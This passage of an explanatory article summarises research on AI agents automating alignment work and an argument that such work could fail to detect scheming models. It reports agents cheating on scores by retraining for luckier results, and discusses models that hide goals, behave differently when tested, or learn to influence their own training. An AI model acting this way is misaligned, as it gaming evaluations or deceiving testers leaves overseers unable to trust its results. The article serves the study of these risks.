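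The score for a method started with the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each of three to five benchmarks. If a model behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers then took the geometric mean of these shares, so that success on one benchmark couldn't make up for failure on another. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the three gaps would score

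(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.2,

although the ordinary average is 0.28. A method that achieved nothing on one benchmark would score zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in almost every comparison in longer conversations, where one AI invented scenarios to provoke the failure and judged the replies. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which fits Amodei's emphasis on variety.

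Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human one for every failure, and on average the agents overtook it after about six hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' top method was the best of about 150 attempts.

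Their monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. All ten of the safer models became worse at following precise instructions, and the check for lost abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best dataset had roughly 2,400 examples, and the early version trained on it scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full training.

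These are strong results for failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive long RL training on other tasks, and they say the results may not apply to research that is hard to judge. A developer would still have to decide whether passing such tests means a model is safe.

### How honest research could lead to false confidence

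Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no AI tries to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps researchers estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases the new model, which then helps to assess its successor. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be about 40%.

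They begin by claiming that an assessment of this kind needs fuzzy judgements. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as tests for honesty or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge what it implies. Engineers can certify rockets and nuclear plants without waiting for them to fail because they understand the physics well enough to predict conditions they haven't tested. Researchers don't yet understand AI systems that well, and an AI system, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

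The second premise is that human judgement on these questions is systematically flawed. Historical cases such as the aether show that experts can be wrong together, but not how often they would be wrong about AI safety. Later experiments corrected many such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, and a correction could come too late if a dangerous model has already been released.

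Training on flawed judgements then leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, as it did with the letter program's invented regulations. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may become too hard for anyone to follow. Human research contains errors too, so the claim is only that errors in automated research will be harder to find.

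The last premise concerns how people combine the evidence. Studies that share an assumption can all be wrong together, and the assumption might be a whole theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model. A new model can also make many studies unreliable at once. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't influence its own training, and the next model might learn how. Researchers could base the assessment on a few important papers, but if an AI chose those papers, the researchers would have to trust its choice.

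Together, these premises make a convincing case that careful review of each result isn't enough. They don't show how likely the catastrophe is, which depends heavily on how much fuzzy judgement an assessment needs. If one decisive experiment could settle whether a model was scheming, for example, most of the problem would disappear.

### Checking whether a training proxy works

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that human approval is not a good enough reward for this work. One alternative is a training proxy, an easily judged task that developers use in place of the task that matters. In their example, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy could be to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since anyone can check those predictions. An AI that predicted the results well might have learned what makes models honest or dishonest. But if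 the tests don't measure honesty reliably, it might only have learned how models behave in tests.

Researchers would have to judge the experiments it designs to find out which, and the proxy was supposed to make that unnecessary. The abilities also have to carry over from training to real use, but Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can keep training on data from real use.

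Researchers could extrapolate by training an AI on problems of level 1, checking its work on levels 2, 3 and 4, and assuming that the trend continues at level 5, where they can no longer check. The trend is reasonable evidence about the AI's skill but much weaker evidence about its intentions, because an AI that seeks approval has no reason to behave differently until it reaches work that its judges can't check.

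Researchers can simulate that point by using tasks that only experts can judge. Clerks could train the letter program on short letters, and the accountant could then mark long answers that the clerks can't assess. Suppose she marks 200 answers, including 50 on questions where clerks usually prefer a wrong figure. If the program is right on 80% of the other 150 but only 30% of these 50, it may have learned to give answers that clerks like instead of correct ones. Before concluding this, the company would have to rule out that the 50 questions were harder, perhaps by checking whether the program does better on them when told that an accountant will mark its answers.

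Researchers can also test a model on completed research. They choose a project whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, give the model the notes and code from halfway through, and compare its conclusions with the project's final results. They can test older models on more projects, because those models' training data ends earlier. The test is limited to questions that people have managed to answer, so it excludes any that a whole field has been getting wrong for decades.

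Neither test works for tasks that nobody can judge. To rely on a proxy for those tasks, researchers would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or a better way to judge the real task. Debate or another method of assisted judgement might provide a better way to judge. It could be too expensive to use on every answer during training, but the company could train the program on short letters and hold debates about a small sample of its long answers. If the debates usually reached the right verdict, the sample would show whether the training had carried over.
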